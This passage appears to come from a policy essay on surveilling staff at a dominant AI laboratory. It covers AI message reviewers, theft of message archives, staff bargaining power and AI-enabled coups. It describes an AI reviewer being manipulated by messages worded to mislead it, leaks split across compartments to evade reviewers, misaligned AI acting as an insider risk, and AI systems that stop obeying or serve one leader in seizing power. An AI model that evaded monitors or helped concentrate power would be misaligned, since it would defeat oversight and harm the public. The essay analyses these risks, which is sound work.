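The AI reviewer needs supervision as well. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff, and notes that common definitions of insider risk include unintended harm. A reviewer that reads every message would have wider access than any person in the laboratory. It could also be manipulated, because it has to read text that the suspected leaker wrote. AI researchers would know better than most people how to word a message to mislead a model.

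A single reviewer would also bring together information that the laboratory had divided among its staff. Under RAND's level 4, a laboratory tries to reduce or eliminate systems that its most sensitive compartments share. It could therefore give each compartment its own reviewer, which would pass on only its alerts. But someone who took a small, innocent-looking piece from each of four compartments might escape notice, because no reviewer would see all four.

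### The archive as a target

If 40 people each generated 100,000 tokens a day, they would produce a billion tokens in a working year. As plain text, that is about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The file would contain their technical discussions, quarrels, health problems and doubts about the work. Anyone who stole it would get knowledge that had previously existed only in conversation.

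AI companies have already had trouble protecting staff messages. According to NDTV, an outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic mentioned business contacts and basic account records when describing the stolen data, so the extent of the breach is unclear.

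Attackers can also get in through surveillance equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 2021 attackers reached customers' video through Verkada, a security camera supplier. An insider with access to the archive could also sell it. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia after passing on private information about users who criticised the kingdom. Prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars.

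Deleting records that show nothing suspicious after 30 days would limit how much a thief could take at once. It would also erase the early evidence against someone who leaks slowly, as Ding did. A laboratory could delete conversations quickly but keep records of file transfers for years, since those would be the most useful evidence in a case like his.

### Staff who can refuse

How much surveillance people accept depends partly on how hard they are to replace. General Groves found this when he wanted the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back in charge within days.

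If just five people at the monopolist laboratory knew how to check a new model, they could refuse to have microphones in their homes, and the laboratory would have to negotiate. They would be stronger if they acted together, but it would be hard to organise quietly while an AI system read their messages, and the laboratory could make one of them a private offer before the group had agreed on its demands.

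Staff whose work AI can do have much less power. The employer can tell them to accept the conditions or leave, and a smaller staff makes future leaks less likely. Their knowledge still gives them some protection, because angry former employees could leak what they know. The laboratory therefore has a reason to treat them well until that knowledge is out of date. A state-backed laboratory might use the same risk to justify forbidding them to leave.

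### Does a leader still need anyone's cooperation?

*AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, points out that seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and anyone involved can warn the public. The paper argues that if AI systems could do these people's jobs and were loyal to one leader, a small group could act without them.

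*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns of loyal automated armies and bureaucracies, and says people could lose influence as less of the economy's income goes to workers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that using human intermediaries usually leaves a paper trail, so a group that relied on AI instead could be much harder to detect.

An employer that depends on its staff has to avoid surveillance that would drive them away. If AI can replace the staff, that limit mostly disappears, and the employer can monitor those who remain far more intrusively. The monitoring would make it harder for them to warn anyone about how the leader was using the AI.

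One commenter on Forethought's post replied that a leader who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. A cautious leader would therefore want some humans who understood the AI well enough to notice if it stopped obeying. Those humans could bargain over their conditions, but they would have less leverage if the leader came to believe that other AI systems could do the checking.

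Another reply is that people outside the laboratory could still act as a check on it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI does much of the work. A monopolist would probably also depend for some time on outside suppliers of chips and electricity. But voters and suppliers can respond only to what they know about, and they would have to learn much of it from the 40 people under surveillance.
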